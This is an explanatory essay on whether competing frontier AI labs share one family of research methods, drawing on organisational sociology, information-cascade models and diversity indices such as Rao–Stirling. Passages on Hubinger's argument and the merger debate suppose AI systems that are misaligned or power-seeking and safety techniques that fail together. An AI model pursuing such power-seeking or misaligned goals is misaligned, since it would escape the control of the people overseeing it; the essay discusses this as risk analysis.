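# Whether competing frontier AI labs already form a research monoculture

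## What a research monoculture is and why it would matter

A research monoculture is a field in which most effort goes into one family of methods, so that one mistaken assumption can affect everyone working in it. The word comes from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of potato can lose its whole crop to one blight. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is about the frontier labs, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. One argument against merging them into a single project is that competition preserves a variety of research methods. This assumes that the labs' methods currently differ. If they don't, a merger would destroy little variety, though it might still prevent variety that would have appeared later.

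### The labs, and what it would mean to unify them

Counts of frontier labs vary. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three "frontier champions" in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The three American labs usually named are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four rulers, four fates"), from August 2026, adds Elon Musk's xAI. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had narrowed the field to Anthropic and OpenAI, with equal model scores and valuations of well over a trillion dollars each. The group can also change quickly. According to Gul, hardly anyone had heard of the Chinese lab DeepSeek before early 2025, when its breakthrough wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

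A unified project would put one organisation, national or international, in the place of these competitors. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a 2024 research note from the organisation Forethought, describes two ways to do this, merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Either would need heavy involvement by the US government. In the discussion that followed, its authors simplified their definition of unification to whether only one project does pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. By that test, a single pretraining project whose models many private companies adapt and sell would count as unified, but several labs under strict rules would not. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines a version that countries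 would set up together and includes a draft treaty. Whether unification would be wise depends on racing, security and the concentration of power as well as on research variety.

### How a model is made

Anyone who claims that two labs use the same methods has to say at which step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the steps as follows.

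Developers first need an architecture, the design of the neural network. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection between them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is an "attention" mechanism, which lets the model pick out the parts of its input that matter most, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence.

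Then comes data. Teams collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material.

In pretraining, a language model predicts each next piece of text in this material. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

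Developers then adapt the base model through post-training. They may train it further on examples from a chosen field. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human raters, or from an automatic check when the task has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content before releasing the product and monitoring its behaviour.

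Developers can also use a cheap shortcut called distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have made highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. The report also says that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, especially those they use only internally. A finding that labs share an architecture therefore covers the step that outsiders can describe most easily. The labs could still differ a good deal in the methods behind much of the recent progress.

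### Three meanings of "monoculture"

"Monoculture" can mean that the labs use the same methods, from architecture to safety techniques. It can also mean that their models behave alike, giving the same answers and making the same mistakes, or that the organisations have similar owners, incentives, policies and staff. Similarity of one kind does not establish similarity of another, though the three are easy to confuse.

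According to the blog post *The Hivemind of Language Models*, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini each recommend *Moon* when asked for an underrated science fiction film. The post reports on *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, which found strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions across different models. Similar behaviour doesn't by itself prove that the labs do the same research. Two networks with quite different designs would both recommend *Moon* if they had been trained on the same film forums, and a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's preferences whatever its own architecture. The similarity is also hard to measure. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, tried to quantify the sameness of AI-generated text and came to think that measuring meaning is close to impossible.

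Similar methods also do not guarantee similar behaviour. If two labs started from nearly identical base models, and one rewarded caution while the other rewarded bluntness, their systems could handle a dangerous request quite differently.

Organisational differences are an even looser guide. According to TMTPost, xAI has merged into the rocket company SpaceX and Google has long been a listed company, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026. These differences don't require the four to train models differently. It matters more for the merger debate that a single organisation can pay several teams to pursue contradictory approaches. Whether it would do so depends on its budgets and managers, and can't be determined by counting companies.

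### Why sameness cuts both ways

Sharing a method can lower the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four labs each use a method with a 10% chance of causing one. If the four methods fail independently, the chance that all four are safe is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one failure. If all four labs use the same method, and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, that chance is 10%.

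Suppose each lab has a 30% chance of finding a safety method that works and that everyone can adopt. If four labs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, compared with 30% if they all make the same attempt.

| Event | Four independent methods | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lab fails (10% each) | 34% | 10% |
| At least two labs fail | 5% | 10% |
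| All four labs fail | 0.01% | 10% |
| At least one lab finds a safety method (30% each) | 76% | 30% |

A short 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that it is lucky the labs are so similar. It said they share a paradigm (deep learning), an architecture (the transformer, with tweaks), a dataset (the text of the internet), a loss (cross-entropy) and an application (a chatbot for the public). If four labs built four different things, any one of them could be dangerous enough to cause human extinction, so the post considered it safer for them all to build the same thing. The similarity also gives safety researchers only one kind of system to study, and working out what happens inside the models would be far harder if every lab used a different network. The post drew the odd conclusions that Google DeepMind is more worrying than OpenAI or Anthropic, because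 its research looked less correlated with everyone else's, and that one drawback of secrecy is that it lets the labs diverge.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on one lab's failure being enough to ruin everybody. The middle rows of the table show what happens otherwise. If the world can survive one failure, perhaps because the other labs' systems still work and can help to contain it, then the relevant risk is two or more failures, and sharing a method doubles that risk. If only a failure of all four is fatal, sharing a method makes disaster a thousand times more likely. The ordinary case against monocultures is that when the shared method fails, it fails everywhere at once and no one has a working alternative.

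The same reasoning applies inside a single lab. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider the common practice of combining several imperfect safety techniques in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven current techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared, with a notable degree of variation. Their analysis involved no experiments and concerns techniques rather than companies. But it implies that a technique with unusual weaknesses can add more protection than a somewhat more reliable one that fails when the others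 do.

The bottom row combines the two examples. It assumes that a safety method, once found, removes the risk for every lab that adopts it, and that the search ends before anyone deploys anything dangerous. With four independent labs, a catastrophe then requires that nobody finds the method and that at least one lab fails, which has a probability of 0.7⁴ × (1 − 0.9⁴), or 8.3%. With one shared approach, the probability is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. But if each lab's chance of discovery rises from 30% to 35%, the independent labs become slightly safer, at 6.1% against 6.5%. Nobody knows the true values to anywhere near five percentage points, so this sort of calculation can't settle whether variety is good.

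This calculation shows that variety among labs helps only if they share their discoveries and adopt one another's. If each of the four independent labs keeps its discovery to itself, each has a 7% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.93⁴, or 25%. With a shared approach, that chance stays at 7%.

In the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a commenter and one of the note's authors disagreed about whether having more projects is safer. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds safe and unsafe systems. More projects mean more draws, and a bad draw does more harm than a good one can repair, because attack is easier than defence. The commenter also doubted that companies would give valuable safety discoveries to competitors. The author replied that a single responsible lab could find and share a general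 solution, or produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking systems, and so change how every other lab behaves. The author expected this benefit to outweigh the harm from bad projects by a large margin at present capabilities and for the next few years, but thought that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. Evidence of danger seems the better of the two examples, because a rival can act on a published experiment without receiving anyone's trade secrets.

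### Whether later developers will copy the first

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the economics of training would make advanced AI systems more alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies. He expected most other organisations to find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival. The few that do compete, perhaps for reasons of national security, will build theirs in basically the same way, because a failed training run is ruinously expensive and it is safer to repeat what has already worked. Developers will then use the first systems to help build their successors, which will therefore be similar too. More reckless developers will eventually enter when costs have fallen, but by then their systems will be well behind the frontier.

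Several companies have paid for their own frontier models rather than licensing one, so for them Hubinger's argument depends on developers copying one another. Hubinger concluded that if they do, advanced systems will be either all aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend, or all misaligned, and to about the same degree. People would then be unlikely to have good AI to hold off bad AI, so it would matter a great deal to get the first advanced system right.

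Critics immediately objected that a claim of similarity has to specify what is similar. Labs may share learning algorithms but post-train on very different data, and alignment may depend mostly on the post-training. Hubinger answered that adapting a general system to particular tasks wouldn't change whether it is aligned, and that the training needed to make it general would look much the same everywhere. That is a prediction about future systems, and the recent shift of progress into post-training gives some reason to doubt it.

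Another objection is that a competitor may copy the first developer's product but save money by skipping safety work that the product doesn't need for everyday tasks. Hubinger thought this unlikely, since everyone building such a system will want it to be aligned and copying the existing safety method is the easiest way to try. That may be right, but a developer who wants alignment may still not pay for all of the testing, and the "lucky" arithmetic is quite sensitive to skipped testing. If the shared method still has a 10% chance of failure, and each of three copiers adds an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by cutting corners, the probability of at least one failure rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 23%.

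## Why rival organisations become alike

Hubinger assumes that later developers will copy the first because a failed training run costs so much. Sociologists and economists have studied this sort of copying for decades, and they describe several ways competitors can end up alike without anyone having shown that their common choice is the best.

### Three pressures

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field look so similar. A field, in their sense, is a recognised line of activity, including the competitors and their suppliers, customers and regulators. They set aside market competition, which Max Weber had credited with the spread of bureaucracy, and looked for other causes. They called the process institutional isomorphism ("isomorphism" means having the same form) and traced it to three pressures.

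Coercive pressure comes from society's expectations and from the organisations that others depend on. It can be a law or something much gentler. DiMaggio and Powell cite neighbourhood associations that believed in participatory democracy but built up a hierarchy because they needed support from more hierarchical donors.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers don't understand their technology well, or their goals are unclear, copying an organisation that looks successful is an easy way to get a workable answer. One large public television station reorganised itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its managers doubted that this was more efficient, and some divisions duplicated each other's work. But the managers were confident that corporate sponsors would see the change as a sign that the station had become businesslike.

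Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained at the same universities and belong to the same networks tend to see the same problems and find the same solutions reasonable, and they take these views from one employer to the next.

DiMaggio and Powell expected all three pressures to operate even without evidence that the copied practice improved performance. They offered twelve hypotheses about when the pressures would be strongest, each with the proviso "other things being equal". The hypotheses concern the structure and behaviour of organisations, so applying them to research methods is an extrapolation. Four of the conditions they describe plainly apply to AI labs.

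Organisations come to resemble those they depend on, and a field becomes more uniform when its members get essential resources from one source or a few similar ones. Frontier labs need advanced chips and enormous amounts of capital, which few suppliers and investors can provide. The labs should therefore be most alike in whatever those suppliers and investors care about, and a lab with its own money and hardware should have more room to differ. Google is the obvious case to check because it designs its own AI chips and can fund research from its other businesses. The LessWrong post that called the labs' similarity lucky described Google DeepMind's research as the least like the other labs', though that was one writer's impression.

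DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations become more alike when nobody knows which technical approach is right. After a short burst of experimentation, they should converge quickly, and newcomers should copy established practice to make up for having no track record. For AI, this predicts rapid convergence after an advance that nobody can fully explain, and new labs that are more conventional than old ones. A run of unconventional newcomers reaching the frontier would count against it.

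When an organisation's goals are vague or disputed, it depends on looking legitimate to outsiders, and copying other organisations helps it do so. Copying also spares its members an argument about those goals. A lab can measure its model's prediction loss to several decimal places, but there is no agreed measure of how "responsibly" it develops AI. Safety policies and governance are therefore likely to converge more than training methods.

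**Professional training.** The more an organisation selects people by academic credentials, the more it should resemble others in its field. Labs that recruit from the same few doctoral programmes, and from each other, should therefore share assumptions about which ideas are worth trying. A lab that hired mostly from other disciplines should differ from them.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) found that most studies assume that organisations in a field grow alike, and that few have tested it. Results also depend on what researchers measure. American schools were more alike at the upper levels of administration than at the levels closer to teaching, while the programmes that American colleges offered became less alike as the field matured. A study of British public organisations found that most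 had complied with the pressure on them but had converged much less on common practices. Another study found that college textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology. This does not fit well with the idea that uncertainty makes organisations alike, because physics is the more settled subject. Physicists may agree more because they know more. Boxenbaum and Jonsson concluded that after three decades it was still difficult to say how well the evidence supports the theory.

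### Alike on paper

Organisations can also copy each other's policies without copying the practices. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, procedures and programmes because the law, public opinion and the professions regard them as proper. These structures often get in the way of the work, and sometimes contradict one another. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means keeping the approved structure without letting it govern daily work. They keep goals vague, treat inspection as a formality, and avoid collecting awkward data. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders help sustain this by taking credentials at face value.

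Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud, because they thought mutual trust could be the best way to get people to make an unworkable set of rules work. They expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge, and their examples include research and development units as well as schools. As a result, organisations in the same industry have similar formal structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice".

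Comparing AI labs' published safety frameworks could overstate how alike the labs are. Two labs could promise the same tests for dangerous capabilities, but one might run them for months and the other over a weekend.

DiMaggio and Powell disagreed with part of this, because they expected real internal changes to accompany the ceremonial ones, making organisations more alike in practice too. They also pointed out that people hired for appearances start defending their own function and can shift the balance of power over time. A safety team that a lab set up to reassure regulators might eventually delay a launch. Meyer and Rowan offer one observable sign of decoupling, the avoidance of inspection, but it is a weak sign here because a company with trade secrets would avoid inspection anyway.

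### The same forces can drive rivals apart

Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, accepted that these pressures exist but objected that researchers had looked only for the cases in which they produce sameness. Beckert put competition back on the list and argued that each force can also make organisations diverge:

- A powerful organisation may want its dependants to differ. Colonial governments built institutions quite unlike those at home. An investor with stakes in two labs might likewise prefer that they make different bets.
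- Professionals choose models that fit what they already have. A practice that works well in one lab may be useless in another with different hardware or customers.
- Imitation requires that people regard the model as legitimate. American cities copied New York's "zero tolerance" policing although nobody had shown that it reduced crime. But German lawmakers in the early twentieth century rejected an estate tax on the British model because they thought it culturally alien, whatever its fiscal merits.
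- Competition on cost between nearly identical products pushes firms towards the same efficient method. When products can differ, firms watch each other in order to find a niche that nobody else occupies.

The last of these probably matters most for the labs. Labs that compete on price and the same benchmarks should converge, while labs that pursue different customers have a reason to differ, at least in post-training. Winner-takes-all rewards would change the incentives again. *Innovators and imitators* gives some support to divergence. It argues that most firms conform to a broad group of other firms, while the few that create innovations or adopt them early compare themselves with one another and try to be different. Frontier labs seem to belong to that minority. But a firm can try hard to make its product distinctive and still build it the same way as everyone else.

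Beckert concedes that the conditions for convergence and divergence are still vague, and most of the examples come from states rather than companies. The objection seems right to me only in that we can't assume rivals must grow alike and have to measure whether they do.

### Information cascades

Economists have an explanation that doesn't require social pressure. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*) showed that sensible people who learn from each other's choices can all make the same mistake. An information cascade occurs when people who have seen what others chose do best to ignore their own information and copy them.

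Suppose two training methods, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one. Each lab runs a private test that points to the better method two times in three. The labs choose in turn, and each sees the earlier labs' choices but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a lab follows its own test.

Lab 1 follows its test. Lab 2 also follows its own, because a result that conflicts with lab 1's choice cancels it out and leaves lab 2 indifferent. The other labs can therefore infer both test results from the choices. Suppose that both labs chose A. A test in favour of A doubles the odds that A is better (2/3 divided by 1/3), so the odds are now 4 to 1. If lab 3's test favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and lab 3 should still choose A. Since lab 3 chooses A whatever its test result, lab 4 learns nothing from that choice. Lab 4 is therefore in the same position as lab 3 and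 also chooses A.

| Tests of the first two labs | Probability | What lab 3 does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Copies the better method |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Copies the worse method |
| One of each | 4/9 | Follows its own test |

The first two labs agree with probability 5/9, which starts a cascade, and one cascade in five settles on the worse method. If the first two disagree, labs 3 and 4 choose as if nobody had chosen before them. By the time six labs have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is 1 − (4/9)³, or 91%.

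This makes agreement a poor guide to the truth. If nine labs all use method A, an outsider who treats their choices as nine independent judgements will put the odds in A's favour at 2⁹, or 512 to 1. If the last seven copied the first two, the odds are only 4 to 1. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes the effect as a complete blockage of learning.

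Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. If lab 3 publishes its result in favour of B, the odds for A drop to 2 to 1. The next lab whose test favours B is then indifferent and follows its test, so choices start to carry information again. Ohio State University's lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give the example of everyone suddenly eating oat bran after a little health news.

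The model fits AI labs where their choices are visible and their failed experiments are secret. It fits less well where a lab can get its own good evidence. A lab whose test is right more than four times in five should trust it over the choices of the two labs before it. Cascades are therefore more likely on questions that only a full-size training run can settle than on those a small experiment can answer. But a lab that expects to copy the earlier labs regardless of its test result has no reason to run the test, so evidence that they were wrong may never exist.

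Public benchmark scores supply some of the missing information, much as prices do in a stock market. But Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which cascades arise even though traders can see prices. Benchmark scores for the popular method also can't show how well a rival method would have done if someone had scaled it up.

### Copying to protect a reputation

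In a cascade, labs copy because they believe the others are probably right. Managers may also copy a choice that they privately think is wrong. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model of this behaviour, able managers receive real information, so their views tend to agree, while poor managers receive only noise. Nobody knows in advance who is able. If several managers make the same choice and it goes badly, their employers may conclude that they were competent but unlucky, whereas a manager who fails alone looks incompetent. The second manager can therefore benefit from copying the first, regardless of the evidence.

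A research director who spends a year's computing budget on a disappointing model can defend the decision more easily if the model was a standard transformer, which many others also chose, than if it was an untried design. Publishing test results could end a cascade, but it would do less for this director, who may already think that the standard choice is wrong. An employer who can judge a decision separately from its outcome would help more. A founder who controls the company also has less to fear from choosing an untried design.

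### Copying or a shared best answer?

The labs may agree on a method because it works best. Their agreement would then be good evidence for the method, and a unified project would probably have chosen it too. If they agree because they copied one another, the alternatives may never have been tested fairly, and competition is preserving less variety than its defenders suppose.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether labs copied one another or reached the same conclusion independently. If four labs independently run tests that are right two times in three, all four will agree 21% of the time. If the tests are right nine times in ten, they will agree 66% of the time. Unanimity is therefore more suspicious when the evidence is weak. A method's popularity also doesn't show that it is useful. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* criticises research on innovation for presuming that innovations benefit those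 who adopt them, which makes it hard to ask when inefficient ones spread and efficient ones fail.

Timing offers some help in telling copying from independent adoption. Labs that respond independently to a common cause, such as a new scientific result or cheaper chips, should adopt a method soon after that cause appears, in an order that has little to do with who knows whom. Copying should follow a prominent competitor's release and spread through personal contacts. One study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe found this pattern at an elite bank, which imitated very prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. If two labs release the same technique within days of each other, neither had time to train a large model in response to the other's release. A longer delay proves little, because a competitor's success is evidence that a method works, and a careful lab might test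 the method before adopting it.

It also matters whether a lab had evidence that a method worked before adopting it. Staw and Epstein (2000) cite research in which technical criteria helped predict who adopted an innovation early, but predicted later adoption less well. The same pattern among AI labs would mean that the first adopters were those with the most to gain, while later ones adopted the method whether or not it suited them. Dated internal test results would be better evidence than this pattern, but outsiders rarely see them.

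A shared detail that brings no benefit is stronger evidence of copying than a useful one. Teachers catch cheats by looking for the same wrong answers, since good students often give the same right ones. Likewise, two labs that independently found the best method would share its useful features, but probably not an arbitrary setting or a harmless mistake. Finding such a match would show where a lab got its recipe, but not that the main method was a bad choice, because a lab can test a method thoroughly and then implement it with someone else's code. Establishing that the detail is useless also takes experiments on alternative designs.

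The most direct evidence of why labs use the same approach is what happened to the alternatives. If the alternatives lost in serious tests at several labs, the labs probably chose the same approach because it works best. If the labs dropped them without a test, or because a competitor had, copying is more likely. The tests also have to be fair, because a new design will usually lose if researchers run it with settings, software and chips that others spent years tuning for the old one.

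## How to measure the diversity of research methods

To find out what happened to the alternatives, we need some record of how many there were, how much work each received and how far each differed from the winning method. People who study AI research have borrowed tools from ecologists, who face the same problem with species, and from energy planners, who face it with fuels.

### Variety, balance and disparity

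In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) notes that people in fields as different as ecology and finance mean much the same thing by "diversity", and divides it into three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the total is divided among them, and disparity is how much the types differ from one another.

Any one of these can mislead on its own. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity supply split equally among lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one split equally among coal, nuclear and renewables, although it has more fuels. Disparity alone can also mislead, because a supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources could reasonably count as less diverse than an equal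 mix of three more similar ones.

The Rao–Stirling index combines all three properties:

D = Σ d_ij · p_i · p_j

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different approaches i and j. The share of total effort that goes to approach i is p_i, and d_ij is the distance between the two approaches, here on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. There is an easy way to read the result. Pick two dollars of research spending at random and look up the distance between the approaches they paid for. D is the average distance you would get. (Stirling counts each pair once rather than twice, which halves every value and changes no comparison.)

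Suppose a field has three approaches, with distances of 0.6 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. If A gets 90% of the effort and the others get 5% each, then

D = 2 × (0.6 × 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.13

If each approach gets a third, D is about 0.47, with the same approaches and the same distances.

Now let four companies divide A's 90% equally between them.

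| Division of effort | D |
|---|---|
| 90% A, 5% B, 5% C | 0.13 |
| One third each | 0.47 |
| As in the first row, but four companies share A and work identically | 0.13 |
| The same, with the four versions of A 0.1 apart | 0.19 |
| The same, with the four versions of A 0.3 apart | 0.31 |

If the four companies work identically, the distances between them are zero and D doesn't change. Stirling required that a diversity measure not depend on how finely the categories are divided. An index without distances doesn't meet this requirement. If each company counts as its own category, the chance that two random dollars belong to different categories rises from 18.5% before the split to 79% after it. Counting labs would also show more diversity after the split, even though the methods are the same.

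The last two rows matter more for the frontier. Once the four companies' versions of A are about 0.21 apart, the differences among them add as much to D as B and C do together. So an analyst who considers the labs' differences in post-training trivial and one who considers them moderately important can disagree about whether the same labs form a monoculture, and the formula can't resolve this disagreement.

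D for the whole field also doesn't show how the work is divided among labs. Suppose effort is split equally between A and C, so that D is 0.4. Two labs might each work on both approaches, or one might work only on A and the other only on C. In the first case, each lab already has the field's full diversity, and a merger need not reduce it. In the second, the managers of a merged lab could end half of the field's work with one decision.

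Very different fields can have the same D. Two equally popular approaches only 0.26 apart give a D of 0.13, as does one dominant approach with two small, very different rivals. *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) objects that the index leaves open how variety and balance should combine, and proposes measuring the three components separately. D also leaves out the value of duplication, even though a second team that repeats an approach may catch the first team's mistakes. A high D isn't a goal in itself either. Stirling warns that diversity is rarely a "free lunch", because diversifying on purpose means putting resources into options that look worse.

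### The narrowing study

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI dates from 2020. In a revised version, *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) started with 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by August 2020. To pick out the AI papers, they took four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, identified their typical vocabulary and searched for it in the other categories. This gave about 100,000 papers.

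They then ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. It found 750 topics, of which they discarded 193, mostly strings of generic academic words. Each paper is a mixture of topics, so adding up the mixtures across papers gives each topic's share. Two topics counted as close if they often appeared in the same papers. The researchers used these shares and distances to calculate three versions of each of three indices: balance alone, the Rao–Stirling index, and an older index by the economist Martin Weitzman that adds up distances and ignores shares.

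Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman index also mostly rose, but levelled off earlier. The broad pattern held with a different topic model, a different definition of an AI paper, and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year, though in some of these versions diversity fell at the end. The study gives stronger evidence that diversity stopped growing than that it shrank.

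Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with the rest. Across thirty samples of 1,000 papers from each group, company research was narrower on all nine measures. A comparison of 188 individual organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusted for how much each one published, gave much weaker results. Companies were narrower in all twelve estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, but the gap was more than twice its standard error in only three. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, and so were MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, though with wide margins of error. Those four universities also collaborated most with companies. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that shared training and networks make organisations alike, but the pattern doesn't establish who influenced whom.

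A bigger problem with using these results in the monoculture debate is that the study measures the diversity of topics rather than methods. Its topics include pandemics, online advertising and self-driving cars. A team that applies one kind of neural network to all three adds three topics but no new method. Deep learning spread into many applications after 2012, so measured diversity could have risen while methods were narrowing. The distances have a similar flaw, because a paper that tests a popular method against its main rival mentions both and so brings them closer together.

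Even a real narrowing might be harmless. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, which summarises the study for policy makers, concedes that concentration might simply mean that researchers waste less effort on dead ends.

### What has changed since

Newer studies extend the record past 2020, and most of them point towards concentration. None measures the diversity of methods directly.

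Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI conference and journal papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics' sizes fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier finding of narrowing, but the dates don't match well. Between 2012 and 2017, balance worsened in their data but improved in Klinger's. Their data cover published papers and Klinger's cover preprints, which may explain the difference. The mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact turning point in either dataset.

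*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the years since ChatGPT by counting keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly over the same period.

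A jump like that doesn't prove that diversity fell. When a topic grows from 4% of a field to 19%, the field can become more balanced, because a small topic has caught up with the larger ones. Where the papers appeared matters more. CVPR, a computer vision conference, had no papers on large language models before 2020, and the subject is now among its ten largest topics. If vision and language researchers used to work with different methods and now share one, disparity has fallen, which a count of topics won't show.

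*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) comes closer to the Rao–Stirling approach, because it measures the average distance between pairs of papers for each year from 2015 to 2025. Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics, while the study describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI. The measure can also pick up similarities in format. Much of the apparently rapid decline in diversity in health and life sciences disappeared after the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases, because the papers' format had converged more than their subjects had.

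The gap between companies and universities may be closing, at least in one field. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets in papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 and found that the two sectors grew more alike, particularly after a change in technology. However, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that company and university teams still differed significantly after adjusting for field, team size, seniority and prestige. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also reports that AI research is concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, but it relies partly on Klinger's study, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

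Patents may cover work that a company never publishes, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the standard patent categories are too broad to measure the diversity of methods and that updates to them lag behind the technology. A category that includes every neural network doesn't separate one lab's training method from another's. Funding figures are more useful for measuring the alternatives outside the labs than the division of effort inside them.

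### What the frontier labs don't disclose

These measures cover only published research. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that their data left out companies' unpublished work, which they expected to be mostly applied and fairly narrow. That was a reasonable guess in 2020, but it is a poor one now because the labs withhold basic facts about how they build their main models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the questions and made the criteria stricter for several of them. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell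 by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about how a company made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26.

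Secrecy biases comparisons between labs, but the direction is hard to determine. If labs publish what everyone already knows and hide their distinctive ideas, the public record makes them look more alike than they are. But several labs could also have found the same technique and kept it secret, which would make them look too different.

The shares of effort are even harder to observe than the methods. Studies that count papers give each one equal weight, whether it reports a student's project or the largest training run of the year. Suppose a lab divides its papers 40%, 30% and 30% among approaches A, B and C from the earlier example, and its computing power 90%, 5% and 5%. Its D is 0.46 by papers and 0.13 by compute. A lab that posts often on its research blog could easily have a gap like this, and an outsider would see only the first figure.

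### The data a proper measurement needs

Several of the transparency index's questions would provide data for the formula if the labs answered them. They cover how a company divides its computing power among teams, how much it used for experiments as well as the final run, what each training stage was meant to achieve, and how its staff are organised. One covers which other models a model derives from, and an honest answer would show whether a lab had distilled a competitor's model.

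These answers would still leave some gaps:

- Compute by team isn't compute by approach. One team may be trying three methods, and three teams may all be working on the same one.
- Some research, including a good deal of safety theory, takes many people and few chips, so a measurement needs staff time as well.
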